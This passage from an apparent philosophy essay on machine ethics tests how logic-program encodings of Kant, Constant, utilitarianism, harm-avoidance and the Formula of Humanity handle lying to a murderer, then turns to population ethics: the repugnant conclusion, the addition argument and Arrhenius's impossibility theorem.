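A natural reply is that you cannot pick your maxim, because it is the principle you really act on. John Doe would lie for money under any name, so his name isn't part of his maxim. Pruss likewise says that no sane person could have a maxim about the neighbour's exact height, which has nothing to do with the reasons for killing him. This reply rules out the most artificial examples, but not cases where a person sincerely acts on a detail that shouldn't matter. Suppose a man steals a bottle of wine every year on his birthday, as a treat, and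 never steals otherwise. If everybody did the same, about one customer in 365 would be a thief on any given day, most shops would stay open, and he would still get his wine. His maxim therefore appears to pass, even though he is stealing.

Barbara Herman, a Kantian whom O'Neill quotes at length, thinks people need some moral knowledge before they can use the categorical imperative. They get it from what she calls rules of moral salience, which they absorb as children. These rules make people notice features of an act that call for justification, such as deception or injury, but do not tell them what to do. A person with a decent upbringing would notice that he is about to deceive the callers and that his friend's life depends on it, and would not think about which floor he lives on.

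This is a believable account of how people form maxims. But O'Neill asks what shows that such rules pick out the right features, and how much they leave for the categorical imperative to decide. Vaccarino Bremner points out that the rules depend on a person's culture and education. Somebody raised to see the Gestapo mainly as officers of the law would test a different maxim from somebody raised to see them as killers, and the test could not give either of them a reason to start again.

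O'Neill later answered that the problem arises for spectators, who have to choose among the many true descriptions of an act that already exists. A person deciding what to do has not yet acted, so she begins with a description, such as misleading the pursuers to save a guest, and asks whether to make it true.

This is correct about the order of events, but the agent still has to know what situation she is in. Vaccarino Bremner objects that seeing some children's behaviour as bullying rather than teasing already gives you a reason to step in. O'Neill agrees that noticing such things matters ethically, though she does not count it as practical judgement. Whatever we call it, this noticing determines which maxim is tested. Vaccarino Bremner thinks that people use what Kant called reflective judgement to revise their maxims when they meet cases that their existing principles do not fit. That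 may be how thoughtful people improve their principles, but nobody could write it into a program as a procedure.

People may sometimes choose a description because of the verdict it gives. Singh mentions critics who worry that Kant's formula forbids a man to marry a man, since humanity would die out if all men did so. Kantians often answer that the proper maxim is to marry the man one loves, which everybody could adopt. This surely describes better why people marry. But a critic could ask whether anyone would have looked for it if the first description had given an acceptable verdict.

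Olson concedes much of this. If Karli murders Jan, she also destroys a collection of cells, and the logic may permit the murder under that description. Olson therefore assumes that somebody has already stated the maxim properly, and accepts that doing so probably takes moral intuition. The logic reduces how much intuition people must supply, but may not remove the need for it. In the hidden-friend case, a programmer who chooses between entering "lie" and "lie to a murderer" is already deciding whether the murder matters.

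## Adding exceptions as default rules

Ganascia's third program allows you to lie to the pursuers. It represents Constant's view that you owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Ganascia expressed this as a general principle that you must always tell the truth and a more specific principle for people who do not deserve the truth. The general principle is a default rule, like the rule that birds fly.

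### Constant's program, rule by rule

In this program, an act of telling has a listener as well as a speaker. The program keeps the Aristotelian rules about consequences and the `worse` predicate, but the agent now does whatever a principle prescribes instead of choosing the least unjust act. The lines below shorten the names Ganascia uses, with P as the person answering and Q as the person who asked.

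```
principle(P,Q,truth) :- not undeserving(P,Q).
principle(P,Q,lie)   :- undeserving(P,Q).
undeserving(P,Q)     :- worst(tell(P,Q,truth),C), worse(C,tell(P,Q,lie)).
```

The first line means that P tells Q the truth unless the program can prove that Q does not deserve it. The second means that P lies to Q if the program can prove this. The third defines the exception, under which Q does not deserve the truth if the worst consequence of telling him is worse than lying to him.

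In the hidden-friend case, the solver reasons as follows.

1. Telling the Gestapo the truth leads to a murder, which is its worst consequence.
2. A murder is worse than any other act unless some line of the program makes the murder better. No line makes it better than a lie, so the murder is worse than the lie.
3. The Gestapo therefore do not deserve the truth.
4. The general principle no longer applies, and the specific one tells you to lie.

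This happens in every answer set. If your wife asks the same question, and telling her harms nobody, you tell her the truth. The Kantian program could not distinguish these two conversations. Ganascia adds that a person who doesn't know where the friend is doesn't need to lie, and can say everything he knows.

### The missing preference

Ganascia points out that the program reaches this verdict although nobody has specified that lying is better than denouncing someone. This is literally true, because the program does not contain the premise `better(tell(P,lie), murder)`, which he had to add to the Aristotelian program without any justification. But the definition of the exception still uses `worse`, and only in one direction.

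The default rules about lying and murder make each worse than the other. The Aristotelian program compared them in both directions and reached no decision. Constant's program stops once it finds that the murder is worse than the lie, without checking the reverse. The table shows two other ways to write the exception, with the facts and the default rules unchanged.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lie if the murder is worse than the lie; otherwise tell the truth (Ganascia's rule) | you lie |
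| Lie if the murder is worse than the lie and the lie is not worse than the murder; otherwise tell the truth | you denounce your friend |
| Tell the truth if the lie is worse than the murder; otherwise lie | you denounce your friend |

Under all three rules, you should tell your wife the truth, so they differ only when the program doesn't settle which of two bad things is worse. Ganascia's rule resolves every such tie in favour of lying. To get the lie from either of the other rules, a programmer would have to add the premise that a lie is better than a murder, which the program was supposed to do without. Ganascia himself uses the middle row's stricter comparison a few lines earlier, where the program discards a consequence only if another is worse than it and not the other way round.

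Breaking ties in favour of lying is harmless when telling the truth would lead to a murder, but it has odd results in other cases. Suppose a colleague asks you when a meeting starts, and you know that if he finds out, he will lie to his boss to get out of it. Telling him the truth leads to one lie, and deceiving him is another. By Ganascia's default rule, each lie is worse than the other. The rule therefore implies that your colleague does not deserve the truth and that you must lie to him about the time.

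The rule is also one-sided in that it ignores the consequences of lying. Wright describes it as comparing the consequences of telling the truth with those of lying, but it compares the consequences of telling the truth with the lie itself. If your lie sends the Gestapo next door, where they shoot a family of five, the program still requires you to lie. The Aristotelian program did take into account the consequences of both telling the truth and lying.

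The definition also doesn't refer to the listener. Under it, an honest postman who asks about your friend within earshot of the Gestapo does not "deserve" the truth, because a true answer would lead to a murder. A would-be murderer does deserve it if his victim is already safe abroad. This fits Constant's remark that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, but it fits less well with the idea that murderers lose a right because of what they intend.

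### May you lie, or must you?

Wright correctly notes that Constant's rule might also permit telling the murderer the truth, and that Ganascia's program has no answer set for this. You may tell the truth to someone who has no right to it, just as you may give money to someone who has no right to it. Ganascia's English sentence says that "you don't have to tell the truth" to someone undeserving, which is a permission, but his code turns it into a requirement to lie.

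A programmer could easily write the permission instead, by letting the solver choose either answer when the listener is undeserving. The program would then have two answer sets, and in one of them you would denounce your friend. This may satisfy people who think giving him up is allowed. Most people who object to Kant's verdict presumably think it is wrong to give him up, and to get that result they need another principle, such as a duty to protect a guest. Korsgaard also needed a further duty, because her argument showed only that you may lie.

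### Wright's alternative

Wright thinks a programmer should not settle a conflict between duties by choosing the exceptions. Her own program makes the conflict visible, produces every consistent way of resolving it, and leaves the choice to a legitimate public authority such as a court. Since she reads Kant's essay as being about legal duties, her example is a witness under oath who could prevent harm by lying about somebody's whereabouts. It has three rules:

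- a duty of truth: a witness must tell the truth
- a permission to lie: a person may lie to prevent harm
- a duty to lie: a person must lie to prevent harm

Each rule has an open exception clause. The lines below are a simplified version of the clause for the duty of truth.

```
must(truth)      :- testimony, not qualified(truth).
qualified(truth) :- not must(truth).
```

The first line means that telling the truth in testimony is obligatory unless something qualifies the rule. The second means that something qualifies the rule if telling the truth is not obligatory. Because each line depends on the other, the solver can either apply the rule or suspend it. With three rules, there are eight combinations of applied and suspended rules.

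| Suspended rules | Result |
|---|---|
| none | contradiction |
| permission to lie | contradiction |
| duty to lie | contradiction |
| duty of truth and permission to lie | contradiction, since whatever you must do you may do |
| all three | no ruling |
| permission to lie and duty to lie | the witness must tell the truth |
| duty of truth | the witness must lie |
| duty of truth and duty to lie | the witness may lie |

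Wright adds a constraint that removes the combination with no ruling. The three remaining answer sets correspond closely to the positions in the old dispute. Kant holds that you must tell the truth, Ganascia's code for Constant requires the lie, and Ganascia's English sentence permits it.

She then imagines that a court chooses the duty of truth and writes into the other two rules that they do not apply to perjury. The program now has a single answer set, but the open clauses stay in place, so the question can arise again in a later case. In another of her examples, a rule against murder conflicts with a rule permitting killing in self-defence, and the law resolves this by adding self-defence as an exception to the first rule. When a killer turns out to have been insane, a new conflict appears, and a second exception resolves it.

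This method is more transparent than Ganascia's program, because nobody can mistake the choice of an exception for a result of the logic. But it gives no verdict until somebody chooses. That suits a court, which has the time and authority to decide, but someone with the Gestapo at the door has neither. The method also gets harder to use as rules are added, since ten rules have 1,024 combinations of suspensions, though contradictions will eliminate many of them. The authority also still needs a reason for its choice, and in this case Wright ranks legal duties above ethical ones.

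### Pablo's two lies

Ganascia returned to Constant's theory almost two decades later with Icard and Bourgne. In slides from March 2025, Icard and colleagues apply several moral theories to Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo Ibbieta, an anarchist in the Spanish Civil War, is a prisoner of the Falangists, who want to know where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is hiding in the cemetery. In the version they use, which simplifies Sartre's plot, Pablo lies twice. He first says Ramon is in Madrid, which is false, and Ramon is safe. Under further pressure, he says Ramon is at the cemetery. He thinks this is false too, but the soldiers go there, find Ramon and kill him.

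The cemetery lie resembles Kant's story about the friend who slips out of the house. In that story, the liar's false belief leads the murderer to his victim. K. W. Sweeney argued in *Lying to the Murderer* (1985) that Sartre built his plot on the examples in Kant's essay.

Icard and colleagues call Constant's theory "principialism" and give it two variants. The desert variant excuses a lie if the listener does not deserve the truth, for instance because he is hostile. The outcome variant, as the slides define it, also requires the lie to turn out better than honesty would have. They also have two variants of consequentialism, one based on the consequences Pablo expects and one on those that actually follow. Some of the verdicts changed in the full paper, which appeared in 2026 with Jeanne Bonnaventure as a fourth author. The table shows which lies each theory permits.

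| Theory | Slides, 2025 | Program in the paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's duties | neither | neither |
| Constant, desert variant | both | both |
| Constant, outcome variant | Madrid only | both |
| Expected consequences | Madrid only | Madrid only, followed by an escape |
| Actual consequences | neither | Madrid only |

In the slides, Constant's two variants differ on Pablo's lie about the cemetery. Under the desert variant, the lie is excused because the Falangists are hostile, regardless of what happens afterwards. Under the outcome variant, it is not excused, because honesty would have turned out better. If Pablo had honestly said "at his family's house", the soldiers would have searched the wrong place and Ramon would have lived.

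This comparison must use what actually happened, because Pablo expected the opposite. In the paper, Icard and colleagues compare the outcomes Pablo believes will follow. They assign a value of −4 to a killing and −3 to harm to a person. Their printed rules, under which the soldiers harm Pablo if they search a place and find nobody, give these totals.

| Pablo's answer | What he expects | What would actually happen |
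|---|---|---|
| at his family's house (honest) | Ramon dies: −4 | the soldiers find nobody and harm Pablo: −3 |
| at the cemetery (a lie) | the soldiers find nobody and harm Pablo: −3 | Ramon dies: −4 |

The lie is better by one point given Pablo's expectations, so the exception applies, but honesty is better by one point given the facts, so the exception would not apply if they were the standard. The change seems right if the theory is meant to guide Pablo, who can act only on what he believes. It also explains why the slides' treatment of expected consequences was puzzling, since the cemetery lie counted as wrong there because of a death Pablo did not expect.

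The one-point margin comes from the values of −4 and −3. If a programmer thought that what the soldiers would do to Pablo was as bad as a death, the two answers would tie at −4. The rule excuses a lie only if it scores higher than honesty, so it would no longer excuse the cemetery lie. Icard and colleagues describe their exceptions as an alternative to a separate priority relation. That is accurate for the desert variant, but the outcome variant contains a priority relation in the form of numbers. They acknowledge that this variant "borrows a utilitarian criterion".

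The paper also answers Wright's complaint about permission and duty. Besides the rule about honesty, both variants include a principle against enabling a killing, which Pablo violates if he expects his answer to lead to one. The exception for undeserving listeners only permits him to lie, but the principle against enabling a killing forbids the honest answer. Silence breaks neither principle, although Pablo expects the soldiers to harm him for it. So he may lie or keep quiet, but he may not say where he thinks Ramon is. This is probably closer to what most people think about the hidden friend than any verdict of the 2007 programs.

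The variants still disagree in another version of the story, where the person asking is a good friend of Pablo's with a private motive for killing Ramon. Pablo again says that Ramon is at the cemetery. The outcome variant excuses the lie because honesty would do more harm, and in the paper this variant no longer requires the listener to be undeserving. The desert variant forbids the lie because the friend is not a murderer "by nature" and so has not lost his right to the truth. But the principle against enabling a killing also forbids the honest answer. Under the desert variant, then, Pablo can only keep silent, and if he had to speak, any answer would be wrong. Kant's theory had the same result in the original story.

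It is strange that a man who intends to kill Ramon should keep his right to the truth about where Ramon is. The verdict depends on whether the programmer includes the fact `murderer(q)`, which labels the listener a murderer. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) criticize a similar shortcut in a program forbidding intentional killing, whose programmer had to state for each act whether an intentional killing had occurred. They want programs to work such things out from causes and rules. By that standard, a program for Constant's theory should derive whether a listener deserves the truth from other facts, such as his plans. Ganascia's 2007 program derived this from the consequences of telling the truth, and would count the friend as undeserving. But then desert adds nothing to consequences, and Constant's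 theory is hard to distinguish from a theory about harm.

### Whether a principle with exceptions is still a principle

Ganascia hoped that formal methods could reconcile generalists and particularists, since a program with default rules can keep a general rule against lying and still recommend a lie in a particular situation. Particularists would not necessarily accept this as a compromise, because they claim more than that rules have exceptions.

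Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that moral thought does not depend on principles. His main reason is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to him. But if you find out that he stole it from a library, Dancy thinks you have no reason to return it to him, not even a weak one that the library's claim outweighs.

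Default rules represent this idea quite well. When the program proves that the Gestapo do not deserve the truth, the requirement to tell them the truth no longer applies, so lying to them violates nothing. Drechsler and Plump's ranking of properties also selects the lie, but records a violation of truthfulness. The ranking is therefore better for someone who thinks the lie is still regrettable, and the default rule for someone who thinks it is not even slightly wrong.

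But if a default rule can represent Dancy's examples, it is unclear why they should count against principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make this argument in *Principled Ethics* (2006). A principle could say that the pleasure an act produces is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic. Pleasure would then count in favor of an act in some cases and not in others, as Dancy says, but the principle would still be fully general.

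Dancy's best reply is that nobody can finish the list of conditions. His example about pain, mentioned in connection with maxims, already needs an exception to an exception.

```
wrong(A)   :- causes_pain(A), not excused(A).
excused(A) :- lawful_punishment(A), not unjust_conviction(A).
```

Causing pain is wrong unless something excuses it, and lawful punishment excuses it unless the conviction was unjust. A surgeon who sets a broken leg needs another exception, and a surgeon whose patient refused the operation needs an exception to that one. ASP can handle any number of these layers, but somebody has to think of each exception, and the solver treats any unwritten exception as nonexistent. A program with only the first two rules would classify the surgeon's act as wrong, with no indication of uncertainty. Dancy and his opponents ultimately disagree about whether the list of exceptions ever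 ends. A program cannot settle this because it contains only the exceptions people have thought of so far.

One could avoid listing the exceptions by saying that lying is wrong unless something makes it all right. This covers every possible exception, but nobody could use it to decide when to lie. Wright's open clauses are of this kind, and they don't settle even a clear case by themselves. When her program contained only the rule permitting killing in self-defence and a case that plainly fell under it, the solver still returned two answer sets, one that applied the rule and one that suspended it.

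Ganascia cites Pekka Väyrynen's *Particularism and Default Reasoning* (2004) for the view that ethical rules are default rules. Väyrynen's later *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* (2009) proposes something between a complete list of exceptions and an empty clause, tying the exceptions to whatever explains the rule. Roughly, the fact that an act is a lie counts against it as long as it has the feature that makes lying wrong. Such a principle has content even though it doesn't list its exceptions, because people can investigate what that feature is and whether a particular lie has it.

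The hidden-friend case shows the appeal and limits of this idea. Perhaps lying is wrong because it takes advantage of a person who is entitled to rely on you. The Gestapo are not entitled to rely on you for help with a murder, so a lie to them lacks what makes other lies wrong, and Constant's exception is justified. Or perhaps lying is wrong because it degrades the liar, as Kant says in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, and a lie to the Gestapo could do that as much as any other. We cannot tell from the principle alone which explanation is right. Still, it makes the disagreement easier to discuss, since two people can consider why lying is wrong without first agreeing on whether one may lie to a murderer.

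A rule with exceptions therefore still deserves to be called a principle if someone who knows the rule and the facts can recognize an exception before deciding what the verdict should be. The empty clause fails this test. Constant's clause about a right to the truth passes only if one can say who has that right without first asking whether it would be good to lie to them. Ganascia's definition passes because the solver can apply it to a new case, but applying it requires comparing the harm with the lie.

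### When exceptions become a ranking

Ganascia's program needs very few comparisons because it includes only two bad things, lying and murder. It goes wrong when another bad thing, such as theft, is involved. If a burglar asks where you keep the silver, telling him leads to a theft, but no line of the program makes theft worse than anything, so by its rules you should tell him the truth. The obvious fix is to add another default rule that makes theft worse than any act unless some line makes it better. Theft is then worse than lying, so the program permits, and in fact requires, you to deceive the burglar.

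Suppose a friend asks whether you like his haircut, and the true answer would hurt his feelings. Hurting people's feelings is bad, so the programmer adds a default rule for that too. Under these rules, hurt feelings are worse than a lie, and you must tell your friend that he looks wonderful. Anyone who thinks you should be honest with him has to add the premise that hurting his feelings is better than lying to him. This premise has the same form as the one Ganascia could not justify, that a lie is better than a murder. So the program can do without an explicit ranking only if every harm it recognizes is bad enough to excuse a lie.

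Exceptions that mention no harms can also amount to a ranking. When Wright's imaginary court writes that the rules about preventing harm do not apply to perjury, it ranks truthfulness in testimony above preventing harm. In her later paper, Wright says that a court faced with two conflicting rules could qualify either one or adopt an explicit priority rule. Making an exception to one rule gives the same verdict in the case before the court as giving the other rule priority, but the two methods differ in later cases, because an exception settles only the conflicts that meet its condition, while a priority rule settles them all.

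This makes exceptions more flexible than the single ordering that Drechsler and Plump use, but exceptions require more premises. If any two of ten rules can conflict, there are 45 pairs to settle, as there were for ten unranked acts, and a pair may need several exceptions where a ranking would need one comparison.

An exception avoids ranking anything only when it follows from the point of the rule, as in the case of the stolen book, where the thief has no claim to weigh against the library's. Constant presumably thought of the murderer in the same way, but his formula that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others is too broad for this. If an employer asks you whether an applicant stole from you when he worked for you, and he did, the truth will harm the applicant, so on Constant's wording the employer has no right to it. One could restrict the formula to truths that help somebody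 to wrong another person. The murderer wrongs your friend, while an employer who turns down a thief wrongs nobody, so this version needs an account of what wrongs people but no comparison between lying and other acts. One could instead restrict the formula to truths that do serious harm, but then somebody has to say how serious a harm must be before it is worse than a lie.

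## Other single principles with rejected conclusions

If a serious enough harm justifies a lie, perhaps we don't need a rule about lying, only a principle about harms and benefits. Philosophers have proposed several such principles. Like Kant's, they settle many cases without an explicit ranking of acts, but have consequences that most people find hard to accept.

### Maximizing total welfare

Total utilitarianism requires you to choose the act that leads to the greatest total welfare, where a person's welfare is how well her life goes for her. If an outcome contains n people with welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, its value is

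```
W = u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ
```

In the hidden-friend case you should lie, because your friend would lose far more by dying than the pursuers would lose by leaving without him. This verdict doesn't require comparing lying with murder. The formula can rank any number of outcomes. The principle is less formal than Kant's, because it assumes that welfare is good and requires an estimate of how well each person fares. But it doesn't list any acts as good or bad, and it applies to every act that affects anybody.

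The best-known objection uses a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson popularized. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy man who has come in for a check-up has organs that would suit them all. She could kill him and save the five. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) scores similar dilemmas by counting 1 for each person who survives and −1 for each who dies. With those scores, killing the man totals 5 − 1 = 4 and sparing him totals 1 − 5 = −4, so the principle requires the surgeon to kill him.

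Lindner and colleagues get the same result when the only way to stop a runaway tram is to push a big man off a footbridge. They mark the push as a bad act, with a value of −1, but this makes no difference because their utilitarian test counts only the facts that hold at the end.

A utilitarian can reply that the surgeon must also count the deaths that could follow if somebody finds out. The killing saves four lives on balance. But suppose there is a 5% chance of discovery, and that a hundred people would then die because they were afraid to go to hospital. Discovery then adds five expected deaths, so the principle forbids the killing. An objector can stipulate that nobody will ever find out, much as Ganascia stipulates that you must answer the pursuers. The utilitarian may then say that our moral reactions come from a world in which no surgeon could be sure of this, and that we shouldn't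 rely on them elsewhere.

This is a good defence for hospitals, but it is weaker against a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, which *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) retells. You are driving to a beach to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and the only path that gets you there in time is so narrow that you would have to run over and kill a man walking on it. Most people think you may not drive on. Yet hardly anyone would give up a life-saving service because of such a death, and the sum is again 4 against −4. Many people would add that even when the fear of hospitals gives the right verdict, it gives the wrong reason, since killing the healthy man is wrong because of what the surgeon does to him.

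### The repugnant conclusion

The formula also applies to outcomes with different numbers of people. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out its implications for comparing a large, flourishing population with a vast one whose members' lives are barely worth living.

| People | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion |

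By the formula, the vast population is twice as good as the smaller one. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) borrows Parfit's picture of what a life at level 1 might be like, in which you work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak. However happy the smaller population is, enough of these lives will always add up to a greater total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers agree with him that it is unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*.

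People who accept the repugnant conclusion may still reject a stronger one, which Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the very repugnant conclusion. Adding a billion people in agony, at −100 each, to the two trillion lowers the total only to 1.9 trillion, so this population still counts as better than the one in which everybody flourishes.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that the formula is right and our intuition is wrong. When we compare the two populations, we tend to imagine living in each and ask which we would prefer. This ignores how many people there are, and whether that number matters is the question in dispute. We also can't really imagine two trillion people, because all numbers beyond a certain size feel much the same.

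The point about imagining ourselves in each population is serious, but the one about large numbers is less convincing, because the comparison also works with small numbers. The formula ranks 2,000 people at level 1 above ten people at level 100, and many of us would probably still choose the ten.

Others have tried to replace the formula. All four replacements in the table below avoid the repugnant conclusion, and Arrhenius's 2000 paper examines the last three in detail.

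| Formula | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare | a billion people live at −100; add a billion at −90 | the addition is an improvement, because the average rises to −95 |
| Total welfare above a critical level of 10 | add 100 people at 9, or five people at −5 | the five miserable lives are the better addition (−75 against −100) |
| Average welfare times 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ..., with one term per person (Yew-Kwang Ng) | one person lives at 100; add two people at 1, or one at −1 | the miserable life is the better addition (94 against 92) |
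| The best-off person counts fully, the next half, the next a quarter, and so on (Theodore Sider) | two people at 10, or one at 12 and one at 7 | the unequal pair is better (15.5 against 15), with less welfare in total |

Sider put his formula forward only as an illustration and rejected it himself, because it favours inequality.

### Never causing harm

A principle that forbids causing harm gives the popular verdict on the surgeon and on the man in the narrow path. It also gives an acceptable result for the hidden friend. It forbids a true answer, because that would cause a murder, but allows a lie that sends the pursuers away, because that harms nobody.

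In Lindner and colleagues' exact definition of the principle, a plan is permissible if every bad fact that holds at the end would still have held had you left out any act in the plan, or any combination of acts. Combinations matter because if a poisoner gives his victim two lethal doses, leaving out either dose would not have prevented the death, but leaving out both would have.

In an ordinary operation, for example, a surgeon cuts open a patient who would otherwise die of appendicitis. The wound and the death are both bad facts.

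| Option | Bad fact at the end | Would it have held without your acts? | Could you have avoided it by any other plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| operate | a wound | no | yes |
| do nothing | a death | yes | yes |

The operation fails the test and doing nothing passes, so the surgeon has to let the patient die, no matter how small the wound is or how much the patient wants the operation.

Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing always passes, because someone who does nothing has no acts to leave out. They also define a stricter principle, modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids both causing harm and allowing harm you could have prevented. The last column of the table shows that under this principle the surgeon may neither operate nor refrain.

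Even the ordinary version can leave you without a permitted act if doing nothing is not an option. Suppose the pursuers will kill your friend if you tell the truth and shoot a neighbour in reprisal if you lie. Silence would pass the test, but Ganascia stipulates that you must answer, and both answers fail.

The obvious repair is to count harm person by person, so that you harm somebody only if you leave him worse off overall than he would otherwise have been. The surgeon may then operate on the patient with appendicitis, who is better off with a wound than dead, but she may not kill the healthy man for his organs. This principle is much more attractive, and it probably matches what people think in more cases than total utilitarianism does, but it still forbids too much. Suppose a vaccine saves thousands of lives and causes one death per million doses. A health service that gives ten million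 doses will kill about ten people, each of whom might otherwise have lived, so the principle forbids a programme that few people would want to forbid.

MacAskill and Mogensen think that a principle that forbids causing harm has a much more serious problem. When you drive to the shop for milk, you slightly delay other drivers. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so your trip has a fair chance of changing who is born. The new people and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. You have no reason to expect your trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, but you can be fairly sure it will cause some, and under this principle the deaths it prevents don't offset the ones it causes.

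They direct the argument at a more moderate view, on which causing harm counts for more than providing an equal benefit. Suppose that a death you cause counts twice as much as a life you save, and that the two are equally likely. Then the expected value is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Getting a bottle of milk isn't valuable enough to outweigh this, so on such a view you should do as little as possible.

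One way to resist is to deny that you cause a harm when it comes about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this reply but don't find it plausible. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to protect the hidden friend, because the pursuers choose freely to kill him, so you wouldn't harm him by telling them where he is. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising response is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which would outweigh the harms you cause in doing so. Many of the people who found the ban on harm attractive would not welcome that duty.

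### Treating people merely as means

Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, permits an operation that hurts a patient for his own good. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns the formula into a test that a computer can apply. A programmer lists the available acts, their consequences, the goals of each act, and which people each act or consequence helps or harms. One event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. The definitions are as follows.

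- You treat a person **as an end** if some goal of your act affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively.
- You treat a person **as a means**, on the narrow reading, if your act or one of its consequences affects her and helps to cause one of your goals.
- On the broad reading, it is enough that your act or one of its consequences affects her, even as a side effect.
- An act is permissible if you treat as an end everyone whom you treat as a means.

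If Bob has his leg amputated to survive, the amputation is a means that hurts him, but the goal, his survival, benefits him. He treats himself as an end as well as a means, so the amputation is permissible. A surgeon who takes a healthy man's organs treats him only as a means, because she has no goal that benefits him, so she may not do it.

Lindner and Bentzen don't discuss the hidden friend, but their definitions apply to it unchanged. Here is a model of the lie in a simplified notation, where `:=` means "happens if".

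```
act:           lie
consequences:  misled := lie
               friend_safe := misled
affects:       misled affects the pursuer (-)
               friend_safe affects your friend (+)
goal:          friend_safe
```

1. Your lie misleads the pursuer, which affects him.
2. If he weren't misled, your friend wouldn't be safe. So misleading him helps to cause your goal, and you treat him as a means on either reading.
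3. Your only goal is your friend's safety, which does nothing for the pursuer, so you don't treat him as an end.
4. The lie is therefore impermissible.

Suppose you answer truthfully, and your goal is to tell the pursuer what he wants to know. This benefits him, so he is an end. Your friend's death harms your friend, but it is a side effect and doesn't help you answer the question.

| Answer | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
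|---|---|---|
| a lie | forbidden, because of the pursuer | forbidden, because of the pursuer |
| the truth | permitted | forbidden, because of your friend |

If you have to answer, the narrow reading requires you to denounce your friend, and the broad reading forbids both answers. The narrow verdict changes if the programmer writes that the true answer itself affects your friend, say because it betrays him. He is then a means on the narrow reading too, and it also forbids both answers.

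Lindner and Bentzen recognize how demanding their principle is. They say that if you defend yourself against a murderer, one of your goals has to be keeping him out of jail, and if you take a taxi, one of your goals has to be the driver's earnings. In another example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Alice is delighted and nobody is worse off, but under the principle Bob has acted wrongly because Alice's happiness wasn't one of his goals. If he makes it one, the gift is permissible.

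You could likewise lie both to save your friend and to keep the pursuer from becoming a murderer. If it is good for a man not to commit murder, one of your goals benefits the pursuer, and the lie is permissible on both readings.

This is the best defence of the formula here, and there is something admirable about lying to a Gestapo officer partly for his own sake. But someone who lies to him only to save her friend has surely done nothing wrong, and the formula still condemns her. The defence also depends on how the programmer models the case. If the model says that the friend's safety affects the officer negatively, because he wants the friend dead, then one of her goals is bad for him, and no further goal can make him an end. Korsgaard also thinks that the formula condemns the lie, but she sets the formula aside when people have to deal with evil. Lindner and Bentzen could add that they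 meant to build a usable principle out of Kant's ideas, not to interpret him correctly, so the fault may lie in the encoding.

### The addition argument

In population ethics, there is a strong argument that no principle, even one less simple than these, can agree with all our firm judgements. The argument starts with three populations.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
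| ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| the same ten at 105, and ten more at 5 | 1,100 | 55 |
| the same twenty, all at 60 | 1,200 | 60 |

Moving from the first row to the second looks like an improvement because the original ten people are all better off and the new people have lives worth living. Moving from the second row to the third also looks like an improvement, since the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If each step makes things better, then having twenty people at 60 is better than having ten people at 100.

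These steps can be repeated. In each round, everyone gains 5% of their current welfare, an equal number of new people appear with welfare equal to that gain, and then everyone shares equally and gains the same amount again. Welfare falls from 100 to 60, then to 36, then to 21.6. (The gains have to shrink because with a gain of 5 every time, welfare would never fall below 20.) After nine rounds, there are 5,120 people with a welfare of about 1. Starting with ten billion people would lead to more than five trillion whose lives are barely worth living, even though each step seemed to be an improvement.

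Huemer needs only one round. He starts with a million people at 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all hundred million at 3. His argument has three premises:

- An outcome gets better if everyone in it gains and new people with worthwhile lives join them.
- An outcome gets better if the same people have more welfare in total and share it more equally.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Philosophers call this transitivity.

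Most opponents attack the premise about adding people. In Parfit's original version of the argument, the first group gains nothing from the added people, so one can doubt that adding them is an improvement. Huemer's version is harder to reject because everyone who would exist in either outcome has a selfish reason to prefer the larger population. The first million gain a point, and the others would rather have a life at 1 than none.

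We could also give up transitivity, but then you could pay for a series of trades and end up with what you started with. Suppose you think A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If you have A, you will pay a little to exchange it for C, a little more to exchange C for B, and a little more to exchange B for A. Huemer argues that we should accept the repugnant conclusion because all three premises are more secure than our dislike of it.

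### Arrhenius's theorem

Arrhenius's theorem from 2000 uses other conditions in place of Huemer's first premise, so rejecting that premise does not avoid the problem. It shows that no principle that ranks all possible populations from better to worse on the basis of people's welfare can satisfy all six of the theorem's conditions.

1. **Dominance.** If two populations have the same size, and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
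2. **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. **Minimal non-extreme priority.** For some number n, adding n people with excellent lives and one person whose life is slightly bad is at least as good as adding n + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.
4. **No repugnant conclusion.** Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, of whatever size, whose lives are barely worth living.
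5. **No sadistic conclusion.** It is never better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good ones.
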